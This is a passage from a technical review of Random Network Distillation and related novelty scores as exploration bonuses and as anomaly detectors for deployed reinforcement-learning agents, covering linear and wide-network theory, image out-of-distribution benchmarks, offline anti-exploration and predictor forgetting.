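Burda and colleagues tested the effect of randomness by modifying RND so that the predictor received the current frame and the agent's action and had to predict the target's embedding of the next frame. Their games repeated the previous action 25% of the time whatever the agent chose, so the next frame was partly random. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the modified bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it was impossible to predict whether one more step would take it across, so the error never went away. The agent's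 final average score was 400, compared with 8,152 for RND and 2,497 for an agent without any bonus.

A monitor based on the modified bonus would have raised alarms at that boundary indefinitely, however often the agent had crossed it. But because the modified bonus compares successive frames, it could also reveal a change in how the game works. Plain RND omits this information so that it has a target it can predict exactly.

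They also tried using the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a frame and then reconstructs it, as the bonus. As with RND, the correct output for each frame is fixed, but the autoencoder may be too limited to reconstruct complicated frames even after long training. An agent with this bonus did better than one without a bonus and worse than one with RND.

RND doesn't remove errors caused by imperfect training. The predictor has to keep learning from new frames, and its error on some familiar frames may still be high when training ends. Calibration rollouts would show how high these errors get, but a threshold set above them would miss any strange input whose error falls below it.

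### Why the predictor does not become the target

Burda and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. A powerful enough training process might find a predictor that matches the target on every input, which would make every score zero and the detector useless. Such a predictor exists, because a copy of the target would do.

In the digit test in "Exploration by Random Network Distillation", ordinary gradient-based training did not generalize far enough for the predictor to match the target on unfamiliar inputs. This is evidence from one experiment and doesn't explain why it happens. The reason is that training compares the two networks only on the observations in the data, and many settings of the predictor's weights match the target there but differ from it elsewhere. Gradient descent starts from random weights unrelated to the target's, and nothing in the data corrects disagreements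 that don't show up on the training inputs.

A linear model illustrates this precisely, although real RND networks are not linear. Each network in the model has a single output, a weighted sum of its inputs. The target computes w*·x and the predictor computes w·x. All the weights in both networks start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ².

A training step on an input changes the predictor's weights, w, by a multiple of that input, so training can change w only within the span of the data, meaning all sums of scaled training inputs. After full training, the predictor agrees with the target throughout the span and keeps its initial random weights in all perpendicular directions.

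Now split any new input x into a part inside the span and a perpendicular part x⊥. The predictor gets the first part exactly right, so its error is (w₀ − w*)·x⊥, where w₀ is its initial set of weights. Each entry of w₀ − w* is the difference of two independent random numbers and has variance 2σ². The expected squared error is therefore

2σ²‖x⊥‖²

Suppose a robot has two sensors, one for speed and one for tilt, and its training data consist of two readings, (1, 0) and (2, 0). The robot has only moved slowly on level ground. The span of the data is the whole horizontal axis, which gives these scores:

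| Speed | Tilt | Distance to nearest training point | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 98 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5σ² |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 50σ² |

A speed of 100 gets the lowest possible novelty score, although it is 50 times the highest speed in the data. A slight tilt at normal speed scores higher. This happens because the linear predictor can work out the target's output at any speed from two readings at different speeds. RND measures the error that remains after the predictor generalizes from its data, and this error need not grow with distance from the data.

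The robot's policy might generalize very differently than the predictor does. A controller that steers well at speeds of 1 and 2 could crash at 100, even if the predictor copies the random function well.

The objection is correct for the linear model once the data are varied enough. If the robot adds a single reading on a gentle slope, such as (1, 0.5), the data span the whole plane. The predictor then matches the target everywhere, so the score is zero for every speed and tilt.

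Deep networks can represent many more functions than a weighted sum can, so a few examples can't determine their output for every input. A reading of 100 would probably produce some error in a real RND, unless clipping hid it. But the linear model shows that error doesn't always rise with distance from the training data, because it depends on how the predictor generalizes.

### Comparisons with Bayesian inference

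The score is easier to interpret if it matches a recognized measure of uncertainty. Burda and colleagues suggested a link to ensembles, building on work by Osband and colleagues. They treated each of RND's k outputs as one member of an ensemble whose task is to predict zero, which makes the average squared error an estimate of the ensemble's variance. They cite work by Fox and colleagues that used errors on this seemingly trivial task as an exploration bonus.

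*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) later compared errors of this kind with Bayesian inference. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions, and uses the data to reduce the weight of functions that don't fit. The result is the posterior, and its spread at an input is the uncertainty there. The paper proved that the uncertainty estimates from fitting randomly drawn functions are conservative, meaning that they never fall below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and that they converge to zero as the amount of data grows.

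The prediction error is plausibly a conservative estimate of uncertainty. If the target is a random draw from the prior, then the best possible guess at its value on a new input, given its values on the training inputs, is the posterior mean. The expected squared error of that guess is the posterior variance. A trained network can't do better than the best possible guess on average, so its expected squared error must be at least as large.

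The linear model fits this argument. Its posterior variance is σ²‖x⊥‖², and the expected RND error is exactly twice that because the predictor's random initial weights add as much error as the target's.

A detector with a conservative score can still miss anomalies, because the guarantee is relative to the Bayesian algorithm and its prior. For the robot at a speed of 100, the posterior variance is also zero, because a prior that allows only linear functions leaves no doubt about the target's output. The score therefore satisfies the guarantee even though the detector misses the anomaly.

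Ciosek and colleagues also tested their estimates on standard image tasks. They report better results than deep ensembles for detecting out-of-distribution inputs and for calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

### The equivalence with ensembles

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the link to ensembles is exact in an idealized case, the limit where the networks' layers become infinitely wide. In this limit, the effect of a training step at one input on the output at another depends on a function called the neural tangent kernel. Training becomes much simpler to describe because this kernel is the same for every random initialization and does not change during training.

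Let e₀(x) be the error of one output before training, which is just the difference between two random networks. After full training on inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the error is

e(x) = e₀(x) − a₁(x) e₀(x₁) − … − aₙ(x) e₀(xₙ)

The coefficients aᵢ(x) come from the kernel and determine how much the correction at each training input carries over to x. When x is one of the training inputs, its coefficient is 1 and the others are 0, so the error vanishes. When x has nothing in common with the training inputs, the coefficients are close to 0 and the original random error remains. As in the linear model, the error depends on how training carries over to x, and the formula has no separate term for distance from the data.

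Now take an ensemble of networks that all train on the same inputs with the same labels y₁, …, yₙ. The output of a member that starts as the random function f₀ becomes

f₀(x) − a₁(x) (f₀(x₁) − y₁) − … − aₙ(x) (f₀(xₙ) − yₙ)

The labels are the same for all ensemble members, so they contribute nothing to the spread between them. The members differ only in the term f₀(x) − a₁(x) f₀(x₁) − …, which has the same form as the RND error. The only difference is that the RND error has twice the variance, because it starts from two random functions, the predictor and the target.

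This explains the main result for RND with K outputs. Half the mean squared error over the outputs has the same probability distribution as the variance of an ensemble of K + 1 networks. The ensemble needs one extra member because its variance measures deviations from its own average, and estimating that average uses up one network's worth of information. An RND with 512 outputs would match an ensemble of 513 separately trained networks at a fraction of the cost. (For a single output, the paper also has an equation that omits the factor of one half, although its proof includes it.)

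A particular RND and a particular ensemble can give different scores even though their scores have the same distribution, because they behave like two independent draws. Both scatter around the variance of an infinitely large ensemble. The theorem implies that the standard deviation of the score across random initializations is √(2/K) of its mean, where K is the number of outputs. This is about 141% for one output, 50% for eight and 6% for 512. A detector with few outputs could therefore miss an anomaly because of an unlucky initialization.

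In this limit, the ensemble's variance depends only on where the training inputs lie and would be the same if all the labels were wrong. So neither the ensemble nor RND can distinguish parts of the environment where the task is easy from parts where it is hard.

The equivalence depends on several assumptions:

- The predictor, the target and the members of the ensemble have the same architecture and draw their initial weights independently from the same distribution.
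- All hidden layers are infinitely wide, so the networks never develop new features during training.
- Training runs to convergence on a fixed data set, with infinitely small steps that each use all the data.

In practice, RND violates all of these assumptions. In the original version, the predictor has two more layers than the target. Both networks have ordinary widths, and the predictor trains on small batches from a stream of data that changes as the agent explores.

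The infinite-width assumption also makes the K outputs independent of one another, even though they share all their hidden layers. In a finite network, the outputs depend on the same learned features, so their errors can rise and fall together. An RND with 512 outputs may therefore contain much less information than 513 separate networks.

Training the predictor to convergence would remove the property that makes RND useful as a bonus. In this theory, a fully trained predictor has zero error on every training input, whether the agent visited it once or a thousand times. The gradual decline in error that resembles a visit count comes partly from incomplete training and partly from new examples covering more of the variation between similar inputs, as in the digit test.

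Zanger and colleagues checked their theory on networks of practical widths. They trained on 10 random points in three dimensions, tested at 5,000 others and approximated the true variance with 512 separate networks. The gap between ensemble variance and RND error fell sharply as the layers got wider. This is encouraging, but ten points in three dimensions are far simpler than camera images. Zanger and colleagues also describe the behaviour of finite networks that learn features as a significant open question.

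The theorem also does not establish that RND is a good detector. It shows that RND behaves like the ensemble, including making the same mistakes. In the experiments on trained agents by Sedlmeier and colleagues, ensembles tracked falling returns well, but they were small and made of finite networks that had learned features for the task. RND learns features for copying a random function, so the two methods may differ most in the networks that engineers use.

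Zanger and colleagues show that the error of ordinary RND does not correspond to a Bayesian posterior, even when the networks are infinitely wide. They construct a different target from the predictor's own gradients at initialization. With this target, the errors behave like random samples from the posterior. An agent that explored with ordinary RND doesn't have this target, so engineers who wanted to use it would have to train a new predictor.

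### Results on photographs

*Novelty Detection Via Blurring* (Choi and Chung, 2019) provides the strongest evidence that familiar inputs can have higher errors than unfamiliar ones. Choi and Chung trained RND on one collection of photographs and tested whether it gave higher scores to images from another. Their networks were much larger than those used for Atari, and the target was built from the first 33 layers of a standard image classifier architecture.

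After training on CIFAR-10, RND usually gave lower novelty scores to SVHN house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. This is also the best-known failure of density models. The AUROC was 0.211, so if one image is drawn from each dataset, the house number gets the lower score about 79% of the time.

Choi and Chung suspected that the detectors reacted mainly to coarse structure. To test this, they blurred images with a singular value decomposition, which breaks each colour channel into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. Dropping the 28 weakest patterns in each channel of a 32 × 32 image leaves at most four and removes most of the detail. RND gave blurred CIFAR-10 images lower scores than the originals throughout training.

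Another test added noise to each image. The noise was a random vector with the component parallel to the image removed, scaled to a chosen fraction of the image's length. In units of 10⁻⁵, the average score was 5.63 for the original images and 5.19 for blurred ones. Adding 5% noise to the originals raised their average only to 5.65, but 20% noise raised it to 6.44.

This pattern resembles the linear model, in which the score depends on the part of an input that the data don't cover. Noise adds components that photographs rarely have, while blurring removes fine detail and leaves the coarse structure that all photographs share. The resemblance is loose because the noise was perpendicular only to the image itself, not to the whole training set.

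Fog, a dirty lens or poor focus can remove detail from a robot's camera images. If RND responds to those images as it did to these photographs, its score could fall just as the policy loses the information it needs.

To correct the problem, Choi and Chung developed a variant called SVD-RND, which adds a second random target for blurred images. The predictor has to match the original target on normal photographs and the second target on blurred copies. The novelty score is still the error relative to the original target. A blurred image now gets a high score because the predictor has learned to produce a different output for it. The table gives the AUROC of both versions. LSUN contains scenes, CelebA contains faces, and TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 contain objects of many kinds.

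| Training images | Foreign images | Plain RND | SVD-RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.211 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.941 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.923 | 0.982 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.079 | 0.983 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.184 | 0.969 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.213 | 0.960 |
| LSUN | SVHN | 0.190 | 0.986 |
| LSUN | CIFAR-10 | 0.430 | 0.795 |
| LSUN | CIFAR-100 | 0.467 | 0.801 |
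| CelebA | SVHN | 0.410 | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.743 | 0.963 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.741 | 0.964 |

Plain RND did worse than chance in 8 of the 12 comparisons. Its results with CIFAR-10 as the training set range from 0.211 to 0.941, so a single successful test is weak evidence of how it will do on other anomalies. This variation may also be why Ciosek and colleagues could report good results on image tasks at about the same time.

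Reversing the score would fix the result on house numbers but ruin the results on LSUN and TinyImageNet. Choi and Chung also applied a typicality test, which flags images whose RND error is far from the average. After training on CIFAR-10, this test had an AUROC of only 0.411 on house numbers, so the errors on house numbers were often closer to the average than the errors on CIFAR-10 images.

SVD-RND scored well, but Choi and Chung chose the strength of the blurring using 1,000 images from each foreign collection. Engineers preparing for unknown anomalies have no such images. A second version avoids this by using several levels of blurring, spaced evenly by how much detail they leave. With four levels, it had AUROCs of 0.964, 0.987 and 0.988 after training on CIFAR-10, about as good as the tuned version. After training on TinyImageNet, it reached 0.984 on house numbers, 0.939 on CIFAR-10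 and 0.923 on CIFAR-100.

The method of blurring also matters. With ordinary Gaussian blur, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was only 0.624. Using rotated copies instead of blurred ones gave 0.853 on house numbers but only 0.777 on LSUN, where plain RND scored 0.941. The artificial examples evidently train the predictor to recognize particular kinds of difference and can make it worse at recognizing others.

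All of these tests used separate photographs from collections that differ in many ways. An agent's observations usually come from one environment and vary much less, which may make novelty easier or harder for RND to detect. Engineers would also have to train SVD-RND specifically for detection, as with the RND networks in the 2025 robot studies, because a predictor trained for exploration was not trained on blurred frames or with a second target.

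## Telling familiar from unfamiliar actions in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have tested RND on data from acting agents instead of photographs, with conflicting results. An offline agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded steps, which suits fields such as healthcare and autonomous driving, where experiments are often impossible. The agent cannot try an unfamiliar action to find out whether it is bad, so it needs a score that identifies which actions are unfamiliar.

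### Subtracting the bonus

Many agents learn a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return after taking action a in state s. Each recorded step contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards a learning target, which is a number and has nothing to do with RND's target network:

r + γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and E is the average over the actions a′ that the current policy might choose in s′.

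The dataset may not contain a′, in which case Q(s′, a′) is a guess. Some guesses are too high, and training steers the policy towards those actions. An online agent would try the overrated action, get a lower return than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline agent never tries it. The error therefore remains, and the learning target passes it on to earlier states.

Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, proposed to subtract an exploration bonus b instead of adding it. Simply replacing r with r − b(s, a) would have little effect, because every pair (s, a) in training comes from the dataset, where the bonus is close to zero. They therefore applied the penalty to the next action:

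r + γ E[Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

Suppose r = 1 and γ = 0.99, and the policy picks the next action with the highest value. A familiar action has a Q-value of 100 and a bonus of 2. An untried action has a Q-value of 130, which is far too high, and a bonus of 50. Without a penalty, the policy picks the untried action and the learning target is 129.7. Subtracting each bonus as a penalty lowers the values to 98 and 80, so the policy picks the familiar action and the learning target is 98.0.

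If an agent could compute Q exactly for every state and action, both ways of subtracting the bonus would produce the same policies, because adding b to every Q-value turns one formula into the other. The difference matters only because the agent must estimate Q from limited data.

Anti-exploration works only if the bonus is low on recorded actions and high on others. These two conditions are the first two premises of the case for a detector, applied to actions. If the bonus were 50 for both actions in the example, the policy would again choose the untried one.

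### A test that RND failed

RND was a natural candidate for the bonus. Rezaeifar and colleagues applied it to actions by feeding both networks the state and action together and training the predictor on the recorded pairs. They used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. One of these, walker2d-medium, contains data from a simulated two-legged walker controlled by a moderately skilled policy.

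Since a dataset contains no examples of what it lacks, they had to make some. They kept the recorded states and replaced the actions in three ways:

- random actions, drawn uniformly from all possible ones
- noisy actions, made by adding Gaussian noise of various strengths to the recorded ones
- shuffled actions, made by exchanging recorded actions between states

Rezaeifar and colleagues then plotted histograms of the bonus for each group. With RND, the histograms for recorded and altered actions hardly differed on walker2d-medium and two similar datasets. They concluded that RND did not distinguish the two groups well enough. They suggested that its success might depend on image observations, from which even random networks extract meaningful features, and on discrete actions such as button presses.

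Instead, they used a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). Its encoder compresses a state and action into 12 numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the action from those numbers and the state. The bonus is the squared difference between the original action and the reconstruction. It was mostly higher for all three kinds of altered action than for unaltered ones, and it rose as the noise got stronger. In the earlier Atari experiments of Burda and colleagues, though, an autoencoder's error was a worse exploration bonus than RND.

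### The replication

Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test on walker2d-medium and got a very different result. Their RND gave clearly higher scores to random and noisy actions than to recorded ones, and it separated the groups about as well as an ensemble of 25 trained Q-functions. Their predictor and target each had four layers and received the state and action joined into one input, so no special architecture could explain the improvement.

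Nikulin and colleagues then searched the code that Rezaeifar and colleagues had released. The only difference they found was that the predictor had two fewer layers than the target. Ciosek and colleagues instead recommend a predictor at least comparable in capacity to the target, so that its error on the training data can fall to zero. But the 2021 paper doesn't list the RND settings behind its published histograms, and Nikulin and colleagues caution that they can't draw a definitive conclusion about the cause.

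A predictor that is too small could plausibly produce the negative result. Suppose it can't represent the target well, so its error on recorded actions varies between 0.4 and 0.8. If an unfamiliar action adds 0.1 to the error, the two groups overlap almost completely. A larger predictor might bring the error on recorded actions below 0.05, so an unfamiliar action with an error of 0.15 would stand out. In this example, the small predictor gives familiar actions too high an error, so a failure of premise 1 looks like a failure of premise 2.

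The replication covered only random and noisy actions. Shuffled actions are harder to detect because the state and the action are both familiar and only their combination is unfamiliar. If the target network's output were the sum of one function of the state and another of the action, a predictor that had learned both functions would have no error on any shuffled pair. Real networks mix states and actions in their hidden layers, so some error can remain, but it may be small.

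This gap matters for a detector because a stuck actuator also pairs an ordinary command with the wrong state. RND's only result on shuffled actions in these two studies is therefore the negative one from 2021.

### How large the predictor should be

Nikulin and colleagues kept their predictor and target networks the same size because a larger predictor sometimes overgeneralized, matching the target on unfamiliar inputs too. They saw this on low-dimensional states, such as lists of joint angles and speeds, and contrasted it with the image-based tasks for which RND was designed. Römer and colleagues gave their predictor two extra layers, as in the original RND, and used it on embeddings of a robot's observations.

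| Experiment | Input | Predictor compared with target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burda and colleagues | Game screens | Two more layers | Better exploration |
| Code released by Rezaeifar and colleagues | States and actions | Two fewer layers | Poor separation, if the published test used these settings |
| Nikulin and colleagues | States and actions | Same number of layers | Good separation of random and noisy actions |
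| Römer and colleagues | Observation embeddings | Two more layers | Useful in combination with a second signal |

These experiments differ in too many ways to yield a rule. *From Curiosity to Caution* made a more controlled comparison, using prediction errors to penalize unusual answers when choosing among a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Its larger predictors copied their target features more accurately, with errors of 0.127, compared with 0.242 to 0.281 for the lightweight ones. But with 512 candidate solutions per problem, the chosen solution was correct 78.4% to 80.2% of the time with the larger predictors and 81.3% to 82.2% with the lightweight ones. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the larger predictors also becoming too good at copying the features of unfamiliar answers.

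The differences are small, and accuracy is only an indirect measure of detection. The networks also copied features of a trained model rather than a random target. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a predictor by its error on familiar data alone, since the predictor with the lowest error can be worse at detection.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, offer an explanation of overgeneralization. They show that for very wide networks with many outputs, the score depends on two things: how strongly the target's values at different inputs are correlated, and how far the predictor carries over what it learned from one input to another. With a single training input, their formula reduces to

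score(x) = 1 − 2ak + a²

where k is the correlation between the target's values at x and at the training input, and a is the fraction of the training value that the predictor carries over to x. At the training input itself, a and k are both 1 and the score is 0. If both are 0.9 at some distant input, the score is only 0.19, so the input looks fairly familiar. If a stays at 0.9 but k drops to 0.1, the score is 1.63. The predictor still extrapolates just as far, but its extrapolation is now wrong.

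In ordinary RND, both networks usually have the same architecture, so a and k tend to be large in the same places. Jeong and colleagues showed this problem by training RND on points arranged in a circle. It gave high scores to some regions outside the circle, but its scores in the empty middle overlapped with those on the circle. If a robot were trained only at low and high speeds, RND might similarly fail to flag medium speeds as unfamiliar.

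Their remedy is to replace the random target network with random cosine waves. The target's outputs at two inputs a distance d apart then have correlation exp(−d²/(2α²)), where the designer chooses the length α. The correlation is 0.61 at a distance of α and 0.01 at 3α, so the data provide almost no information about the target at inputs more than 3α from every data point. On simple two-dimensional datasets, this change separated regions covered by the data from uncovered ones more clearly. A very small α made the scores noisy, and a large one blurred the boundary. The predictor's width made little difference, which suggests that its size matters less when the target is hard to extrapolate.

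On realistic tasks, Jeong and colleagues measured only returns. On the D4RL scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. They reported averages of 87.8 on locomotion and 76.6 on mazes for their agent, compared with 82.5 and 61.0 for an RND agent. However, Nikulin and colleagues had reported 85.2 and 76.6 for their own RND agent, which would leave a small advantage on locomotion and none on mazes. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different numbers of runs and test episodes.

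### Lowering the score by gradient descent

Nikulin and colleagues' RND score separated familiar from unfamiliar actions well, but when they first used it as a penalty, the resulting policies did worse than those of older methods without RND. They suspected that the policy could not reach the actions with low scores. In training, gradient descent moves the policy's actions toward lower scores by following the slope. A score can rank familiar actions below unfamiliar ones and still have so many bumps in between that its slope often points the wrong way.

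To test this, they removed the Q-function and trained policies mainly to lower the score, with a small extra term to keep actions varied. Recorded actions have the lowest scores, so a successful policy should end up imitating them. They ran the experiment on three datasets with four designs for combining state and action inside the target network. With three of the designs, including the simple one that joins state and action into one list, the scores stayed far above those of recorded actions, and the policy's actions sometimes moved further from the recorded ones.

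The fourth design, feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), succeeded. The target network processes the action into a list of features h, and the state determines how to rescale and shift each one:

FiLM(h, s) = γ(s) × h + β(s)

Here γ(s) and β(s) are lists of numbers computed from the state, and the multiplication is entry by entry. This γ is not the discount factor. If the action features are h = (2, −1), with γ(s) = (0.5, 3) and β(s) = (1, 0), the result is (2, −3). Another state would transform the same action features differently.

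The difference showed in a toy problem with four states and two-dimensional actions. With the joined list, the slopes were noisy and pointed toward the correct actions only from nearby, while with FiLM they were smooth and pointed there from everywhere. Nikulin and colleagues only hypothesize that the same happens in larger problems.

Their final agent, SAC-RND, used FiLM in the target and averaged 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets. An ensemble method with up to 500 Q-functions averaged 84.4, and the best compared method that used neither an ensemble nor RND averaged 73.6. A million training updates took about 20 minutes with SAC-RND and about seven hours with 500 Q-functions. They tuned the penalty weight separately for each dataset, and the best values ranged from 0.1 to 25.

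Detection uses only the score, not its slope, so the obstacle that FiLM removed doesn't count against RND as a detector. That obstacle may have contributed to the poor performance of the RND agents in the 2021 study, but it can't explain the study's histograms, which involved no policy training. The high returns of SAC-RND are only indirect evidence of good detection, because they came from making the score easier to minimize.

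Policy training could still affect a detector in one case, where engineers use the same two networks to train an agent by anti-exploration and later to monitor its actions. Anti-exploration pushes the policy towards actions with low scores, so some low scores might reflect this pressure rather than real familiarity. Engineers could avoid the problem by training a second RND with different random weights and using it only for monitoring.

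### From strange actions to strange environments

Random actions are an easy test for a novelty detector because they rarely resemble anything in the data. A trained walker coordinates its joints, while uniform random commands move each joint independently. A deployed agent seldom acts randomly, and its policy keeps choosing sensible-looking actions while the environment changes.

Both studies took states from the dataset and paired them with unfamiliar actions. The positive result therefore shows that an unfamiliar action in a familiar state raises the score. Neither study tested whether the score responds to unfamiliar states in which the policy acts much as usual, as a detector for new environments must. Nikulin and colleagues published their comparison as histograms for a single dataset, without an AUROC or a false alarm rate, and they acknowledge that they ran no experiments with images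 or discrete actions.

Later work has moved towards detecting unfamiliar states, though mostly with other scores. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2024) trains policies partly on simulated steps from a learned model of the environment. Simulated episodes can drift from the data, so the method ends an episode when a second network's certainty gets too low. Training pushes this certainty towards 1 for recorded state-action pairs and towards 0 for recorded states paired with random actions. This cutoff is close to a detector with a threshold, but it runs on simulated episodes during training.

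Srinivasan and Knottenbelt warn that networks of this kind extrapolate poorly to states outside the data, where they can favour or penalize the wrong actions. A score can therefore separate actions well in familiar states but become unreliable in a new environment, where it is needed for detection. Their network is not RND, but an RND trained on state-action pairs is also not trained on unfamiliar states.

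*Beyond Penalization* (2026) trains two diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove added noise. One reconstructs recorded actions given the state, and the other reconstructs recorded states. For a deployed agent, a score from each model could help show whether an alarm came from an odd situation or from an odd response to an ordinary one.

RND can also take pairs of successive states as input. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) trains it on such pairs from expert demonstrations and uses the error to steer a policy towards expert-like behaviour. Like a density of whole transitions, a score on pairs might detect familiar states that arrive in an unfamiliar order. The method uses this score to compare expert data with other data in offline training, so its response to altered gravity or a stuck actuator is untested.

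## What happens when a bonus built to shrink is used after training

An exploration bonus that works as intended has almost vanished in familiar states by the end of training. Under the usual rule of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, the bonus is 0.1 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 10,000. Suppose engineers keep the bonus as a novelty score after training and set the alarm threshold at 0.05. The detector then raises an alarm in every state with fewer than 400 visits, since 1/√400 is 0.05. Halving the threshold raises the cutoff to 1,600 visits.

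Premise 1 requires low scores in well-visited states, so shrinking doesn't by itself disqualify the bonus. But a count of visits doesn't show how the visits ended. Premise 3, that the scores stay informative after training stops, also depends on what the engineers then do with them.

### Familiar failures

A delivery robot might drive off the edge of the same loading ramp 10,000 times in simulation before its policy learns to take another route. The novelty score at the edge would then be 0.01, a fifth of the threshold. If a blocked corridor later forced the real robot back to the ramp, the detector would raise no alarm. The score is low because the robot visited the edge so often in training, but the policy may never have learned a safe move there.

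The low score is correct in the sense that the agent has little left to learn about the ramp after 10,000 crashes, so epistemic uncertainty is low. An alarm for places like this would need another signal, such as a low expected return.

Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, recorded something similar in the Atari game *Jamesbond*, where the character can move in only one direction. They took an episode played by an agent after 20 million frames of training and picked out the moments when a missile, an enemy or an obstacle was about to kill the character. They then scored those moments with RND networks from 20, 60 and 100 million frames of training. Every moment scored lower at 60 million frames than at 20 million, which means that imminent death had become more familiar by this measure. The scores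 had risen again by 100 million frames, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to forgetting.

### Updating or freezing the score

Engineers can let the score keep learning after deployment, but then, as with the cracked lens, a lasting hazard will soon score as normal. Suppose a pipe leaks oil onto a warehouse floor and a robot facing the leak takes ten observations per second. With a count-based score, the visit count reaches 400 in 40 seconds and the alarm stops. An RND predictor that keeps training will also stop flagging the leak, and how quickly this happens depends on its learning rate.

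A frozen score has the opposite problem. If the company repaints the floor, the robot may drive as well as before, but the score stays high on every trip. Operators who see a permanent alarm will probably start to ignore it.

The score can drift even when the network weights are frozen. The original RND code of Burda and colleagues normalizes each pixel by its running mean and standard deviation. If these keep updating on the robot after its camera image darkens, the normalized pixels gradually return to their usual values, and the score can fall. Dividing the score by a running estimate of its spread causes a similar drift, because a long series of high scores raises the divisor.

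A third option is to retrain the predictor at chosen times on chosen data. Someone could inspect the new floor, add images of it to the data and retrain. The detector would then treat the floor as familiar because a person had approved it, and it would still treat the oil as unfamiliar unless someone approved that too.

### Which experience to fit

For the first fit, engineers could use everything the agent saw while exploring, only episodes of the final policy, or only its successful episodes. Römer and colleagues chose successful episodes for their robots. There appears to be no published comparison of all three on the same agent, but an ideal score, low on its fitting data and high elsewhere, would give these results:

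| Situation | All exploration data | Final policy's episodes | Successful episodes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final policy's usual route | Low | Low | Low |
| A harmless side room that only early policies entered | Low | High | High |
| The ramp where early policies crashed | Low | High | High |
| A situation in which the final policy often fails | Low | Low | High |
| A place no policy ever reached | High | High | High |

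Fitting on the final policy's episodes catches the ramp but also raises a false alarm in the side room. Fitting only on successful episodes can also catch situations in which the final policy often fails, but only if the observations differ from those in successful episodes. Someone has to decide which episodes succeeded, and with few episodes, a rare but safe manoeuvre may look new.

Keeping the score from exploration is the easiest option because it needs no new data. The score corresponds to the first column of the table only if the predictor is still accurate on everything the agent saw.

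### Predictors that forget

RND's predictor trains on observations roughly in the order they arrive. Neural networks that learn from a changing stream often lose what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lee and Kim (2019) warned in *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution*, a paper on simulated combat aircraft, that the predictor mainly learns about recent states, so its error on earlier ones can rise again. If engineers froze such a predictor, it would raise false alarms in places the agent had visited many times.

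Hwang and colleagues found that RND's error on the opening frame of *Jamesbond* rose during training. Every episode starts with that frame, so the error should have fallen.

They looked for the cause in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell shows its own fixed list of 32 random numbers. The agent starts in the centre, moves at random and cannot re-enter the starting cell until the next episode. RND trained on one observation at a time for a million steps, under three schedules:

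- Without resets, the error on the starting cell rose.
- With episodes of 200 steps, it kept falling.
- With episodes that got ten steps longer each time, it rose.

In the last case, the agent began about 450 episodes, so it saw the starting cell about 450 times. A true count of 450 gives a score of 0.047, just under the 0.05 threshold, but RND's error grew as visits accumulated. This schedule resembles ordinary training, where an agent usually survives longer as it improves.

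The wide-network theory of Zanger and colleagues helps explain the effect, because training on one state also changes the error at another. Suppose the neural tangent kernel is 0.5 between two states, A and B, and 1 between each state and itself, and their errors start at 1 and −1. Training on A until its error is 0 moves B's error to −1.5. Training on B until its error is 0 then moves A's error to 0.75, so A's squared error, which had fallen from 1 to 0, rises to 0.56. A second round of training on A and then B lowers it to about 0.04, which is why frequent resets help.

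Hwang and colleagues also tested how forgetting affects exploration. In a maze of six rooms, they used true visit counts but multiplied them by a factor slightly below 1 at every iteration. Without this decay, the agent reached an average return of 0.6 within ten million steps. When the counts lost 0.1% per iteration, the return was almost zero. At that rate, the count of a state that the agent visits in one iteration out of 100 levels off at about 10. The state's score never falls much below 0.32, so a detector with a threshold of 0.05 would always treat the state as unfamiliar.

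Some environments cause little forgetting. In *Breakout*, the screens resemble one another and the same bricks return after the agent has cleared them. Hwang and colleagues infer from this that forgetting isn't a problem for RND there, which would explain why its game scores were similar to those of their own method. This is less direct evidence than the rising error in *Jamesbond*.

That method, FARCuriosity, keeps several predictors. When the current predictor's error exceeds ten times its running average, the method stores that predictor and starts a new one. It retrieves a stored predictor when the agent returns to a scene similar to the one that triggered the switch. In *Jamesbond*, this kept the opening frame's score roughly level after about 30 million steps, and the average game score was 13,073, compared with 2,946 for RND. But in *Montezuma's Revenge*, FARCuriosity scored 0 and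 RND scored 210. A deployed monitor would also have to stop creating new predictors, since each one would learn the strange scene that triggered it.

Lee and Kim's simpler remedy is to store features of past states with the target network's outputs and train the predictor on samples from this memory. Engineers who refit RND after training can do much the same by shuffling all the stored data and training on it repeatedly. A predictor taken directly from the end of exploration hasn't been trained this way.

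### How fast the error falls

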